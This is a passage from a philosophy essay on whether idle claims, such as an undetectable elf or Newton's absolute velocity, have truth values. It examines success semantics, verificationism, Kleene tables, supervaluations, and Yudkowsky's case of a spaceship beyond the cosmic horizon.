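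But some ordinary beliefs fail in the same way. Papineau considers the belief that there are no agents and the belief that all my actions are doomed to failure. If there were no agents, nobody could succeed at anything. If all my actions were doomed, an action based on that belief would fail too. Neither belief can have a truth condition that guarantees success, yet both are easy to understand, and the first is plainly false.

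### Building a belief from its parts

Papineau answers that people build beliefs out of concepts, and that a concept gets its meaning from what it contributes to all the beliefs that contain it. "Agent" and "failure" occur in many beliefs that guide action successfully, such as the belief that a rival agent is about to buy the house. Those beliefs determine what the concepts stand for, and we can then combine the concepts into a belief that nobody could successfully act on.

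Papineau needs this idea to rule out wrong truth conditions, even for useful beliefs. In elementary logic, an "if and only if" statement is true whenever both sides are true. So the statement "actions based on the belief that snow is white will succeed if and only if grass is green" is true, because snow is white, so those actions do succeed, and grass is green. If we could read truth conditions off such statements, the belief that snow is white would be about grass. Papineau avoids this by first asking what "snow" and "white" contribute to other beliefs, such as those of someone looking for snow to melt or white wool to dye.

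Ramsey endorsed the principle that a sentence's meaning must result from the meanings of its words, and Simon Blackburn later built a version of success semantics on it. According to González de Prado Salas, Blackburn starts with words or their mental equivalents. He holds that a word refers to a thing if, when actions based on representations containing the word succeed, they typically do so partly because of something about that thing. He starts with words partly because this makes it easier to deal with sentences that people rarely or never use.

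This approach gives the elf sentence a truth condition. People use "path" and "here" to find their way. They use "not" in nearly everything they do, and "detect" when they look for gas leaks or tigers. "Elf" is harder, since no action has succeeded because of an elf if there are none. But we can explain the word as "a small person with pointed ears", and people successfully use "small", "person" and "ears" every day. The sentence is then true if there is a small person with pointed ears on the path whom nobody can detect.

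The same approach doesn't work for the student's belief that Wulky Wilkinsen is "retropositional", because neither that word nor the jargon that explains it guides anyone in doing anything except passing the exam. A pragmatist can therefore dismiss the jargon without dismissing the elf example.

A pragmatist might object that combining meaningful words doesn't always produce a meaningful sentence. "The number seven is asleep" contains only familiar words, but it is hard to say what would make it true. The worry is reasonable, but the elf sentence doesn't use an ordinary word in such an odd way. Like the tiger sentence, it says that a certain kind of creature is in a certain place.

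The pragmatist could argue that "person" is useful only because people have effects: we see them, hear them and bump into them. If the word helps us act successfully only because of such effects, perhaps having them is part of what it means to be a person. Then "there is a person here who has no effects" is a contradiction, like "there is a bachelor here who has a wife". Contradictions are false, so the elf sentence would be false, and "there is no such elf" would be true. The pragmatist would have shown that the villagers were right to deny that there is an elf, rather than that there was nothing for them to deny.

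Papineau says his theory has "radically anti-verificationist implications". So someone can hold that action gives our concepts their meaning without holding that every meaningful claim must be relevant to action.

### Many beliefs at once

One objection, which applies to all beliefs, useful or not, is that people hardly ever act on one belief alone. A man who correctly believes there are cookies in the cupboard may still fail to find them if he has a false belief about where the cupboard is. In a passage Nanay quotes, Blackburn says that even someone who has grasped a fact may have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" that misdirects her.

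The obvious repair is to say that the belief's truth guarantees success *if his other beliefs are also true*, but this uses truth to explain truth conditions. Papineau replies that we should work out the truth conditions of all the man's beliefs together, like unknowns in simultaneous equations. The cookie belief combines with a belief about the kitchen when he wants a snack, and with a belief about mice when he decides where to put a trap. We look for the assignment of truth conditions that best explains the successes and failures of all these actions.

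But Papineau points out that the equations have more than one solution. Suppose we reinterpret a villager's thoughts so that "the well" refers to the church and "the church" refers to the well, and adjust every predicate to match, so that "holds water" applies to the church if and only if the well holds water. Every true belief stays true, and every satisfied desire stays satisfied. The principle that true beliefs lead to satisfied desires therefore can't determine which interpretation is right.

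To choose between them, we need an independent way to say what a desire is for. Papineau appeals to biology. On his account, a desire is roughly for the result that led evolution or learning to favour it, so a thirsty villager wants water and not a church. Another proposal is that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. Papineau objects that eating salted peanuts can make people want more of them, and that people sometimes stop wanting grapes they can't reach. A thesis from the University of Alberta, also called *Success Semantics*, instead starts from "immediate desires", whose content doesn't depend on the person's other mental states.

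### Hidden obstacles

Robert Brandom raised a harder problem in *Unsuccessful Semantics* (1994). Someone whose beliefs are all true can still fail because of something she never thought about. For example, a man may correctly believe that there are cookies in the cupboard and know where the cupboard is, but somebody has locked it. He fails to get the cookies although none of his beliefs is false, so true beliefs don't guarantee success.

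Whyte's reply was that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. The man's "no-impediment belief" is false if the cupboard is locked, so he does have a false belief after all. Nanay thinks this reply fails on either way of understanding the extra belief:

- It may be whatever belief a person needs in order to be motivated to act. But people often try things that they aren't sure will work. They need only think that they have a chance, and that can be true even when they fail.
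- It may be whatever belief has to be true, along with the others, for the action to succeed. But then true beliefs guarantee success by definition, and we learn nothing about what any of the other beliefs mean.

González de Prado Salas thinks the second criticism is "too quick", because we can still learn something by comparing different actions. Suppose a cook believes the water in a pot is boiling. She may use the water to cook pasta, which will go wrong if the pasta is rotten. She may also use it to set a thermometer to 100°C, which will go wrong if the water is too salty. Rotten pasta doesn't affect the thermometer, and salty water is fine for cooking pasta. By comparing the two actions, we can leave both obstacles out of the truth condition of her belief.

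But very low air pressure would spoil both plans, because water then boils at a much lower temperature. We can rule that obstacle out by considering a third action, but there might be another obstacle to all three. González de Prado Salas imagines a wizard who casts a spell on exactly the actions that the cook would base on this belief. He concludes that we may never finish separating "the water is boiling" from "and no wizard interferes". He also rejects Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel's proposal that people who act successfully implicitly know that there are no obstacles, because Whyte's definition needs a false belief when people *fail*, and this proposal doesn't supply one.

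Treating beliefs as made of parts reduces the problem. "Water" also occurs in beliefs about rivers, and "boiling" in beliefs about oil, so a wizard who bewitched only the pot wouldn't affect most of the actions that give these words their meaning. González de Prado Salas doubts that Blackburn's version avoids the problem completely, since some obstacles might affect every action that involves a given word.

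Nanay responds by returning to Ramsey's narrower scope and applying the idea only to the mental states that directly guide our movements, as when someone reaches for a cup. According to González de Prado Salas, Nanay also requires only that a correct representation make success more probable, not that it guarantee success. This seems a sensible theory for cases like the chicken and the cup. But the villager's belief in the elf doesn't directly guide his movements, and he expresses it in words, so neither Ramsey's theory nor Nanay's implies that it lacks a truth condition.

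If the objection about obstacles works, it also weakens any argument from success semantics that the elf sentence has no truth condition. "The water in the pot is boiling" clearly has a truth condition. If we can't isolate it by looking at successful actions, then failing to find one for the elf sentence by the same method is poor evidence that it has none.

### Does the truth condition explain the action?

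Butterfill (2001), in *Awareness of Belief*, objects that success semantics reverses the order of explanation. Suppose Molly wants to stay dry and has a belief that leads her to take an umbrella. It seems natural to say that she *should* take it because she believes it will keep her dry. But on the pragmatist's account, what she believes depends on which actions her belief should lead to. That explanation would then rely on a fact that already depends on whether she should take the umbrella.

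Butterfill compares beliefs to maps. Suppose somebody can use a map to find her way around the German city of Bielefeld but has no idea why the map works. We can tell her that it works because it represents Bielefeld. But if "represents Bielefeld" only means "gets you where you want to go in Bielefeld", we have told her nothing new.

A defender can accept part of this objection. The poison in the caterpillar explains why abstaining benefits the chicken, and success semantics is consistent with that. But success semantics can't easily provide a reason for a believer to act one way rather than another. The chicken doesn't need such a reason, because its bad experiences explain what it does. People, however, ask each other for reasons, and they usually answer by saying what they believe.

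Butterfill suggests that the two sides may be describing different abilities. One is the ability to predict what people will do by learning which beliefs go with which actions, while the other also includes explaining why those actions make sense. Success semantics describes the first ability quite well. On this proposal, it may be a good account of how we keep track of one another's behaviour without being a complete account of truth.

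### True beliefs succeed robustly

The American philosopher Robert Nozick made a more modest connection between truth and success in *Invariances* (2001). *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) quotes his suggestion that people first became interested in truth because true beliefs serve almost any purpose. A false belief may help someone once, but Nozick calls such success "not robust" because false beliefs are a poor basis for pursuing other goals in other situations.

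The man with the fast watch shows the difference. Suppose that he always reaches the platform when his watch shows the time at which he thinks the train leaves:

| His watch | He thinks it leaves at four (true) | He thinks it leaves at five (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Catches it | Misses it |
| An hour fast | Catches it after an hour's wait | Catches it |
| An hour slow | Misses it | Misses it |

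The false belief helps him only when a second mistake cancels it out. The true belief helps him in two of the three cases, and would also help him do other things, such as tell a friend when to meet him. The true belief doesn't guarantee success, so the locked cupboard is no objection to Nozick's claim.

Lopez-Paz applies the idea to machine learning. The paper is mainly about how companies train language models, but one of its examples is the simple statistical problem of estimating a quantity from either one of its causes or one of its effects. Suppose a farmer wants to know how ill her hens are. She can go by how much poison each hen ate or by how much the hen droops afterwards. A number e measures how much the doses vary and how much other things affect the hens' health.

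In a flock where e is 2, Lopez-Paz's equations give an average squared error of 4 for the estimate from the poison and 0.89 for the best estimate from drooping, so the farmer does much better by looking at drooping, the effect of the illness. But if she uses the same two rules in a flock where e is 0.5, the error from the poison falls to 0.25, while the error from drooping is still 0.80. The right rule for drooping changes from flock to flock, but the right rule for the poison doesn't, because a given increase in poison makes hens more ill by the same amount everywhere.

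If the farmer judged the rules only by how well they predicted in the first flock, she would choose the less robust one. Lopez-Paz therefore proposes judging a statement's truth by whether it holds up across relevant changes of situation, not by how probable it is in one setting. The paper reports only limited evidence that a training method based on this idea beats ordinary training. It also leaves open which changes are relevant, something Nozick thought scientists could discover only gradually, as they discovered the facts.

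Robust success is good evidence that a belief is true, but even very robust success doesn't make it true. Lopez-Paz quotes Nozick's example of Newton's physics, which is false but makes good predictions wherever it closely matches Einstein's. For centuries people used it successfully for almost every purpose they had. If robust success were all there was to truth, Newton's theory would have been true until somebody found a use for a better one.

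Testing for robust success also can't settle whether the elf exists, because believing in it and denying it serve a villager equally well in all circumstances. Nozick's point is about beliefs that help people because of how things are, as the farmer's belief about the caterpillars helps her kill rats. The villager gets his water because the path leads to the well, whether or not the elf exists.

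## Absolute velocity and the idle parts of working theories

Newton's physics, which people used successfully for centuries, contained a claim as idle as the one about the elf. Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed, invisible container that would exist even if there were no bodies in it. He thought every body is either at rest in this space or moving through it at some speed, whatever other bodies are doing. He took the centre of gravity of the solar system to be at rest, but his laws imply that nobody could ever find out whether he was right.

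### A speed that nobody could measure

Let x be a body's position in absolute space at time t, measured along a straight line. Now imagine a second universe that differs from the first only because every body in it has an extra speed v back along the line. The body's position in that universe is

x' = x − vt.

1. The distance between any two bodies is the same in both universes, because (x₁ − vt) − (x₂ − vt) = x₁ − x₂.
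2. Every body's velocity is lower by v, so the difference between any two velocities is the same.
3. Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes. Subtracting a constant from a velocity doesn't affect that rate, so every acceleration is the same.
4. In Newton's theory, gravity depends only on masses and distances, so the forces are the same too. Since force equals mass times acceleration in one universe, it does so in the other.

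Rulers, clocks and brains are made of bodies, so they behave identically in both universes. The Earth travels round the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second. If the Sun is at absolute rest, that is also the Earth's absolute speed. If the whole solar system is moving at 100 kilometres per second in the direction the Earth is now heading, the Earth's absolute speed is 130. Either way, astronomers will see the same eclipses and a rocket will need the same fuel to reach Mars. The claim that the Sun is at absolute rest is therefore idle by the definition used for the elf.

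Newton still had a reason to believe in absolute space. When someone spins a bucket of water, the surface stays flat at first, while the bucket turns around the water. Later the water turns with the bucket and climbs its sides, although it is now at rest relative to the bucket. Newton concluded that the water climbs because it is rotating relative to space itself. Rotation therefore makes a practical difference, since it can make the water spill. But a space that gives bodies an absolute rotation also gives them an absolute velocity, which makes no difference to anyone. The philosopher of physics DiSalle observes that velocity is relative in Newton's laws, while his absolute space implies a real distinction between rest and uniform motion.

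### Leibniz's objection

The German philosopher G. W. Leibniz argued against absolute space in the *Leibniz-Clarke papers*, his exchange with Newton's ally Samuel Clarke. He held that God does nothing without a reason. If absolute space existed, all its parts would be exactly alike, so God could have no reason to put the universe in one place rather than another, or to set it moving through space.

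*Mr. Leibnitz's Fourth Paper* adds that two states nobody could tell apart are the same state under two names. To suppose that God moves the whole universe in a straight line and alters nothing else is to suppose "a change without any change".

Clarke answered that a ship can move without a man in the cabin noticing. Leibniz replied, in the fifth paper as The Newton Project reproduces it, that motion doesn't depend on being observed, but "it does depend upon being possible to be Observed". The man could go up on deck and look at the shore, but there is nothing outside the universe against which anyone could observe its motion. Leibniz's requirement is close to the standard Peirce adopted in 1905, when he asked what a test would show.

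Newton's own laws don't support Clarke's further claim that everything in a moving universe would feel a jolt if God suddenly stopped it. A passenger lurches when a ship stops because the ship stops before she does. If God stopped the ship, the passenger and everything else at the same moment, nobody would lurch, because, as Newton himself had shown, equal and parallel accelerations don't change how bodies move relative to one another. A universe that God set spinning would have been a better example for Clarke.

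If, as Leibniz holds, there is no motion without a possible observation, then the claim that the universe is moving is false, and he doesn't conclude that it is neither true nor false. But elsewhere in the fifth paper he says that anyone who claims God might have created the same world sooner "would say nothing that is intelligible". So he moves between calling such claims false and calling them meaningless.

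Leibniz's argument about names probably doesn't apply to the elf. A path with an elf on it has one more creature than a path without one, and an all-seeing God could observe the difference. The two are different states of affairs even if villagers can't tell them apart. Leibniz's rule about possible observation would exclude the elf only if God's observations didn't count.

### False, or an open question

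A pragmatist could say that "the Sun is at absolute rest" has no truth value because nothing we do depends on it. Many physicists and philosophers would say it is false, because better theories don't include absolute space.

Acuña's *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence* describes one such theory, neo-Newtonian space-time, which keeps Newton's predictions. It includes distances between simultaneous events, but no fact about whether a place at noon is the same place as one at one o'clock. Because no places last through time, nothing has a speed relative to them.

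Dropping absolute velocity doesn't require dropping acceleration, because the theory defines acceleration without absolute space. Suppose a car speeds up for ten seconds. At the start it is at rest relative to a body A that no forces act on, and at the end it is at rest relative to another such body, B. If B is moving at 20 metres per second relative to A, the car's average acceleration was 2 metres per second per second. We can calculate this without knowing A's absolute velocity, as long as that velocity didn't change.

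Acuña calls absolute velocity meaningless in this theory, but it doesn't follow that Newton's sentence was meaningless. We understood it well enough to prove that no experiment could test it, and we know it would be true if there were a lasting space in which the Sun stayed put. If there is no such space, it is natural to say that the Sun is neither at rest in it nor moving through it. "The Sun is at absolute rest" and "the Sun is moving through absolute space at 100 kilometres per second" are then both false. This doesn't threaten bivalence, because neither sentence is the denial of the other. Someone might prefer to say that these sentences presuppose absolute space and lack a truth value without it, as "Mary has stopped smoking" may if she never smoked. They would then lack a truth value because the space doesn't exist, not because the claim is useless.

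The case for calling the claim false rests on simplicity, like the villagers' case against the elf. Acuña says that if a hypothesis is superfluous, that strongly indicates that it represents nothing physical. But this indication can mislead, because absolute space could exist without affecting any measurable velocity.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen leaves that question open. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he imagines infinitely many versions of Newton's theory that differ only in the velocity they assign to the solar system's centre of gravity. If any of them fits everything observable, they all do. A scientific realist, who thinks that accepting a theory means believing it, must supposedly believe one of these versions, but could have no evidence for choosing it over the others.

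Van Fraassen's alternative is constructive empiricism, the view that science aims only at empirically adequate theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes his rough definition, on which a theory is empirically adequate if what it says about observable things and events is true. He also describes a "scientific agnostic", who believes an accepted theory is empirically adequate but believes neither that it is true nor that it is false.

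Van Fraassen still takes theories to mean what they appear to mean, whereas many earlier opponents of realism treated unobservable things as convenient fictions. The English positivist A. J. Ayer called van Fraassen's course "rather surprising" in *Saving the appearances*, in the London Review of Books. Van Fraassen's position doesn't help a pragmatist with truth-value gaps, since someone who is agnostic about the Sun's absolute speed can grant that there may be a right answer. It is closest to the inquiry thesis, because it lets scientists ignore the question.

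Acuña objects that the example shows only that Newton's theory had a superfluous part. He points out that physicists never debated the correct value of v, though philosophers since Leibniz have debated whether v makes sense. This is a good reply for the realist, who can believe that Newton's laws hold without picking a velocity, just as someone can believe that a pack of cards is in some order without guessing which. The realist can also drop v and believe the neo-Newtonian version. But this doesn't refute constructive empiricism, as Acuña acknowledges, and the agnostic can still wonder whether the simpler theory is true.

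### Healey on claims with too little content

Quantum physics provides a better precedent for denying a truth value to a grammatical sentence. In *A Neopragmatist Intervention in Science*, Richard Healey rejects the idea that statements function to represent the world, and asks instead what people use them for. On his account, how much content a claim has depends on the reliability of the inferences to and from it. For example, "The electron is in the left half of the box" has plenty of content if we can reliably infer it from a flash on a detector and use it to predict the next flash.

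Quantum theory uses a formula called the Born rule to give each possible result of a measurement a probability. Several theorems show that the rule can't consistently give probabilities to every claim about a system's position, momentum and other properties. Healey therefore applies it only to claims with enough content. He identifies these claims using models of decoherence, which describe how a system's interaction with its surroundings alters its quantum state. Claims about a particle's precise position and its precise momentum never both have enough content at once. A claim with too little content in some physical context can't be assessed as true relative to that context, so it doesn't state a fact there.

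Healey even allows that a claim could be true relative to one context and false relative to another, in imaginary cases where physics prevents two observers from comparing their results. He adds that no actual experiment will separate people in this way, so scientists can treat their results as absolute facts.

None of this makes truth depend on usefulness. Staking her house on a particle's momentum doesn't let a gambler give the claim about its momentum any content. Healey says that decoherence occurs naturally, even when nobody is present to measure anything. A pebble on a planet that nobody will ever visit can therefore have a position, and an idle claim about that position can be true.

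Claims about absolute velocity do badly by this standard. From "the Sun is at absolute rest" we can infer that the Earth's absolute speed is 30 kilometres per second, but such inferences only lead from one claim about absolute velocity to another. No observation supports any of these claims and no prediction follows from them, so they resemble the student's explanation of "retropositional" in further jargon. On Healey's account, the claim about the Sun would probably have too little content to be true or false, which is a version of the meaning thesis. He has a further reason to avoid the gap thesis, because he accepts the schema that a statement that P is true if and only if P, which is hard to combine with gaps.

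He also follows Ramsey in treating scientific laws as rules of inference, not as descriptions that are true or false. A rule that assigned the Sun an absolute velocity would never change what anyone expected to observe, so a physicist could drop it without deciding whether it was false.

### A tiger and an elf in one sentence

The idle part of a theory is easy to remove when the theory states it as a separate postulate. But the theory as a whole, including its claim about absolute velocity, still predicts eclipses, so it isn't idle even though part of it is.

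"There is a tiger and there is an elf" has the same structure. Suppose a walker on the short path gives each creature a credence of 1% and treats the two as independent. She is certain to be mauled if the sentence is true, but has only about a 1% chance of being mauled if it is false. So the sentence as a whole isn't idle, even though the elf adds nothing to the danger.

If every proposition that isn't idle has a truth value, the elf can now get one by keeping useful company. The philosopher Carl Hempel used an argument of this kind against the positivists. His argument, as *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004) presents it, concerns the sentence "This is red and the Absolute is lazy". A version for the village uses "There is a well and there is an elf":

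1. There is a well. Villagers need water, so the whole sentence matters to what they do, and by the pragmatist's test it is true or false.
2. If it is true, both halves are true, and "there is an elf" is true.
3. If it is false, the half about the well can't be the reason, so "there is an elf" is false.
4. Either way, "there is an elf" has a truth value.

### Ayer's criterion and Church's sentence

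Ayer had tried to state verificationism precisely enough to separate science from metaphysics. In the first edition of *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he counted a statement as factual if, together with other premises, it entails an observation statement that those premises don't entail alone. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that any statement passes this test, because the criterion doesn't restrict the premises. For example, "There is an elf" and "if there is an elf, the well is full" together entail that the well is full, and the second sentence doesn't entail this alone.

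The second edition, of 1946, restricts the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* sets out two ways for a statement to pass:

- It is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if together with observation statements it entails another observation statement that they don't entail alone.
- It is *indirectly verifiable* if together with other premises it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises don't entail alone. Each of those premises must be true by definition, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

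This blocks the trick with the well, because "if there is an elf, the well is full" doesn't satisfy any of the conditions on premises. But the American logician Alonzo Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a two-page review, found a sentence that does. Take three observation statements that are logically independent of one another, such as "the bell is ringing", "the well is full" and "the gate is open". Then build this sentence:

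*Either the bell is not ringing and the well is full, or the gate is open and there is no elf.*

1. Suppose this sentence is true and the bell is ringing. The first alternative is out, so the second holds, and the gate is open. "The bell is ringing" doesn't entail this alone. So Church's sentence is directly verifiable, and Ayer's rules allow it as a premise.
2. Now suppose that Church's sentence is true and there is an elf. The second alternative is out, so the first holds, and the well is full.
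3. Church's sentence doesn't entail alone that the well is full, because its second alternative could be true while the well was empty.
4. So "there is an elf", together with a permitted premise, entails an observation statement that the premise doesn't entail alone. It is indirectly verifiable.

The same construction works for any statement S in place of "there is an elf", with one complication at step 3. For some choices of S, Church's sentence might by itself entail that the well is full. Its second alternative, "the gate is open and not-S", would then entail this too. So not-S and "the gate is open" would together entail an observation statement that "the gate is open" doesn't entail alone, which would make not-S directly verifiable. This shows only that the *denial* of S passes, so we must also assume that a sentence has a meaning if its denial does. Few verificationists would want to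 reject that assumption.

Ayer never found a version of the verification principle that worked, although he still thought that evidence and meaning were closely connected. By 1973 he required only that a metaphysical theory have some explanatory value. Absolute space met that standard when it seemed to explain Newton's bucket experiment, but the Sun's speed through absolute space explained nothing.

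The pragmatist's definition of idleness withstands Church's objection better than Ayer's criterion did. On this definition, a claim is idle if it wouldn't change the probability of any outcome, given anything that people might have *observed*. A villager can observe that Church's sentence is true only by seeing that the bell is silent and the well is full, and the claim about the elf then changes no probabilities, so it remains idle. Hempel's argument still works even though that claim is idle, because it relies on the sentence about the well and the elf, which is not.

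### Testing the parts

The pragmatist can block Hempel's argument by testing only simple sentences, then working out the status of compound ones from their parts. "There is an elf" fails the test, so it is neither true nor false. The usual rules for "and", "or" and "not" don't cover such sentences, but the American logician Stephen Kleene devised a set that does, known as the strong Kleene tables, where these sentences are labelled "neither".

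| A and B | B is true | B is false | B is neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A is true** | true | false | neither |
| **A is false** | false | false | false |
| **A is neither** | neither | false | neither |

| A or B | B is true | B is false | B is neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A is true** | true | true | true |
| **A is false** | true | false | neither |
| **A is neither** | true | neither | neither |

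| A | not-A |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| false | true |
| neither | neither |

In these tables, a compound sentence gets a truth value whenever one part settles it. One false half makes an "and" sentence false, and one true half makes an "or" sentence true, whatever the other half is. Meaningness follows the same pattern in two examples. Joining "snow is white" to a piece of nonsense with "or" yields a truth, while joining them with "and" yields something meaningless. But the tables suit the gap thesis better than the meaning thesis, because it is hard to see how a sentence could express a proposition if half of it expresses none.

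For the village, the tables give these results:

| Sentence | If there is a tiger | If there is no tiger |
|---|---|---|
| There is a tiger and there is an elf | neither | false |
| There is a tiger or there is an elf | true | neither |
| There is an elf or there is no elf | neither | neither |
| There is an elf and there is no elf | neither | neither |

Hempel's argument now fails at its first step, because "there is a well and there is an elf" has no truth value. But "there is a tiger and there is an elf" also has no truth value, even when there is a tiger. A walker who hears that warning and takes the detour may save her life, so the pragmatist, who tied truth to usefulness, has to deny a truth value to a useful claim.

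"There is an elf or there is no elf" is no longer true, and "there is an elf and there is no elf" is no longer false. Every other law of logic that can be stated with "and", "or" and "not" also stops being true, because a compound is neither true nor false when all its parts are neither.

Physics raises a different problem for testing parts of a theory. Acuña retells Henri Poincaré's story of flat creatures who live on a disk that gets colder towards its edge. They and their measuring rods shrink in the cold, so they never notice the shrinking, and their measurements suggest that they live on an infinite curved surface. One of them proposes that the world is a finite flat disk on which everything shrinks towards the edge, and this theory fits the measurements equally well.

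"The world is a finite flat disk" doesn't predict how many rods will fit between two points without an account of how the rods behave, and that account doesn't predict it without the shape of the world. If each part has to pass alone, both fail, and the tables give no truth value to a theory that makes excellent predictions. The pragmatist could let a part pass if it yields predictions in combination with others, but that brings back Ayer's extra premises and the need to rule out sentences like Church's. Ayer accepted that we test whole theories against experience, which leaves us some choice about which part to revise. Ramsey's followers avoid this difficulty by building a sentence's content from words that work in *other* sentences, but on their approach the elf sentence has a truth condition.

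### Filling the gap both ways

Van Fraassen also devised a way to keep the laws of logic while allowing gaps. He introduced this method, called supervaluations, in 1966 for sentences containing names that refer to nothing. We fill each gap first with "true" and then with "false", and work out the compound sentence each time by the ordinary rules. The compound sentence is true if it comes out true on every filling, false if it comes out false on every filling, and otherwise neither.

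"There is an elf or there is no elf" is true again because it is true on both fillings, and "there is an elf and there is no elf" is false again because it is false on both. But when there is a tiger, "there is a tiger and there is an elf" is still neither true nor false, because it is true on one filling and false on the other. So the repair doesn't help with the walker's warning.

The method works well for velocity. Each filling assigns the Sun a different absolute velocity, as van Fraassen's versions of Newton's theory do, and x' = x − vt converts one filling into another. "The Earth is moving at 30 kilometres per second relative to the Sun" is true on every filling, so it is true. "If the Sun is at absolute rest, the Earth's absolute speed is 30 kilometres per second" is true for the same reason. The strong Kleene tables would make this conditional neither true nor false if we read "if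 A, then B" as "not-A or B". "The Sun is at absolute rest" is true on one filling and false on the rest, so it is neither true nor false.

The drawback is that an "or" sentence can be true when neither of its halves is. It is true that there is an elf or there is no elf, but neither "there is an elf" nor "there is no elf" is true. Similarly, it is true that the Sun has *some* absolute velocity, but it isn't true of any particular velocity that the Sun has it.

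The status of a compound sentence also no longer depends only on the status of its parts. Suppose a villager adds a claim about an undetectable gnome. "There is an elf", "there is no elf" and "there is a gnome" are all neither true nor false. Yet "there is an elf or there is no elf" is true, while "there is an elf or there is a gnome" is neither. The pragmatist, who turned to the parts to work out the status of the whole, must now also track how the truth values that could be assigned to those parts are connected.

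The method also requires rejecting the schema that the proposition that p is true if and only if p. On the filling where there is an elf, "there is an elf" is true, but "it is *true* that there is an elf" is false, because truth now requires being true on every filling, and the elf sentence isn't. The two sides of the schema differ on that filling, so the schema isn't true. Neither a deflationist nor Healey can accept this.

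Supervaluations make the most sense when the fillings are different ways to complete what somebody said. If there is no absolute space, "the Sun is moving at 100 kilometres per second" is incomplete until the speaker adds what it is moving relative to, and each choice is as good as any other. This would be true even if somebody's life depended on the answer. "There is an elf on the path" isn't incomplete in this way. Its two fillings describe paths with different numbers of creatures on them, and the villagers can't make one correct by choosing it.

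## A spaceship beyond the reach of any signal

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether a spaceship still exists once it has travelled so far that nothing on board can ever affect the people who launched it. Unlike the Sun's absolute velocity, which never made a difference to anyone, the ship could have mattered a great deal to those people before it went out of reach.

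The universe is expanding, and the expansion carries distant things away faster than near ones. In the simplest model of an accelerating universe, a ship that drifts with the expansion at a distance d recedes at a speed of Hd, where H is a constant. If the ship sends a radio signal home at the speed of light, c, the signal's own distance d from Earth changes at the rate

Hd − c.

When d is greater than c/H, this rate is positive, so a signal heading straight for Earth still gets further away. At today's rate of expansion, c/H is about 14 billion light years. Once the ship crosses this limit, called Earth's horizon, nothing that happens on board can ever affect anyone on Earth.

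### The simplest laws

Yudkowsky begins with a photon fired into the empty space between clusters of galaxies. He thinks it would be silly to believe that the photon vanishes when we can no longer interact with it, partly because that would violate the conservation of energy. A commenter objects that people accept this law only because energy has been conserved whenever anyone checked. The objection is fair, because "energy is always conserved" and "energy is conserved except beyond Earth's horizon" fit every test on Earth equally well.

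Yudkowsky chooses between such laws by simplicity, which he measures by the length of a description. In one method, Solomonoff induction, this is the length of the computer programs that could simulate the universe. Simulating another billion galaxies would take more memory but no more code, because the same equations govern them all. A rule that deletes things at the horizon would take more code. Each extra bit of code halves a theory's starting probability, so if the deletion rule adds 20 bits, a universe without it is initially about a million times as probable as one with it, and no observation on Earth will change that ratio.

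Twenty bits may be too few to specify the rule, because it has to single out Earth. Every place has its own horizon, and Earth lies beyond the horizons of some distant galaxies, so a law that deleted whatever had passed out of *anyone's* reach would delete Earth too.

Yudkowsky calls the ship an "implied invisible". People believe the laws of physics on the evidence, and those laws imply that the ship continues to exist, so nobody needs a separate opinion about it. An elf on the path would be an "additional invisible", because the laws imply nothing about it and anyone who believes in it has to add it to them. Yudkowsky first says that we shouldn't believe in additional invisibles, then suggests instead that we leave their prior probability unchanged, as the villagers do when they give the elf a low credence.

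The laws imply less about the crew than about the ship, since the crew's deaths would not violate conservation of energy. We can estimate the crew's chances of survival from medical records and tests of the engine. But someone who insists without evidence that a plague killed everyone on board in the fortieth year is adding an event we can't observe to what the laws imply.

### Two engines

Suppose the mission's director cares about its crew of 100 and has to choose between two engines. Both will run perfectly until the ship crosses the horizon, so Earth will receive the same reports whichever engine is used. After that, the sturdy engine will keep running, but the cheap one has a 30% chance of failing and killing everyone. The director counts each surviving crew member as 1 and the extra cost of the sturdy engine as 5.

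- With the cheap engine, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 = 70.
- With the sturdy engine, it is 100 − 5 = 95.

She should buy the sturdy engine. She should also be willing to pay for a test that would show whether the cheap one will fail. With the test, her expected value would be 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 100 = 98.5, so the test is worth 3.5 to her. If she counted only what people on Earth will observe, the test would be worth nothing, and she should buy the cheap engine to save money.

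Let v be her credence that the ship vanishes at the horizon. The sturdy engine saves an expected 30 × (1 − v) lives but loses 5, so it is the better choice as long as v is below 5/6. If v is one in a million, it hardly affects her decision, but if she were certain that the ship would vanish, she should buy the cheap engine. People on Earth would expect the same observations whether they believed "the ship carries on" or "the ship vanishes", but they should choose a different engine depending on which they believed.

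The crew will make their own observations, so the claim about them passes the positivists' test, as do the claims about the house a woman left in her will.

To separate observation from action more completely, suppose the ship carries only seeds and a machine to plant them. The director wants a forest to grow on a lifeless planet, although nobody will ever see it. Her choice of engine still affects whether it grows. A positivist could reply that somebody might have travelled with the seeds, much as Peirce said in 1905 that somebody might have scratched the diamond. But if only observations that somebody will actually make count, the claim about the forest passes the test by action but not the one by observation.

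### When contact ends

Once the ship has crossed the horizon, the director can do nothing more for the crew. A pragmatist who counts only future actions might say that "the crew is alive" then stops being true or false for the director, as the claim about the coins did when the shopkeeper melted them.

That would undermine her choice of engine. She bought the sturdy one for the years after the crossing. If there is no truth about whether the crew is alive in those years, the engine can't make it true that they are, and she has wasted her money. So her reasoning before the launch depends on the claim still being true or false after contact ends.

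It is also hard to say when contact ends. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay point out that people on Earth would never see the ship cross the horizon. It would seem to slow down and grow redder as it approached. In the simple model, a message sent a day before the crossing takes about 400 billion years to arrive, and one sent a day after never arrives.

Suppose a second ship travels halfway between Earth and the first. It can still receive messages that the first ship sends after crossing Earth's horizon, but by the time they arrive, the second ship has crossed the horizon too and can't relay them to Earth. If a claim stopped being true or false once contact was lost, "the first ship's crew is alive" would be true or false for people on the second ship but not for people on Earth. The first ship's crew could also say that there was no longer any fact about whether Earth had survived, though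 people on Earth would disagree.

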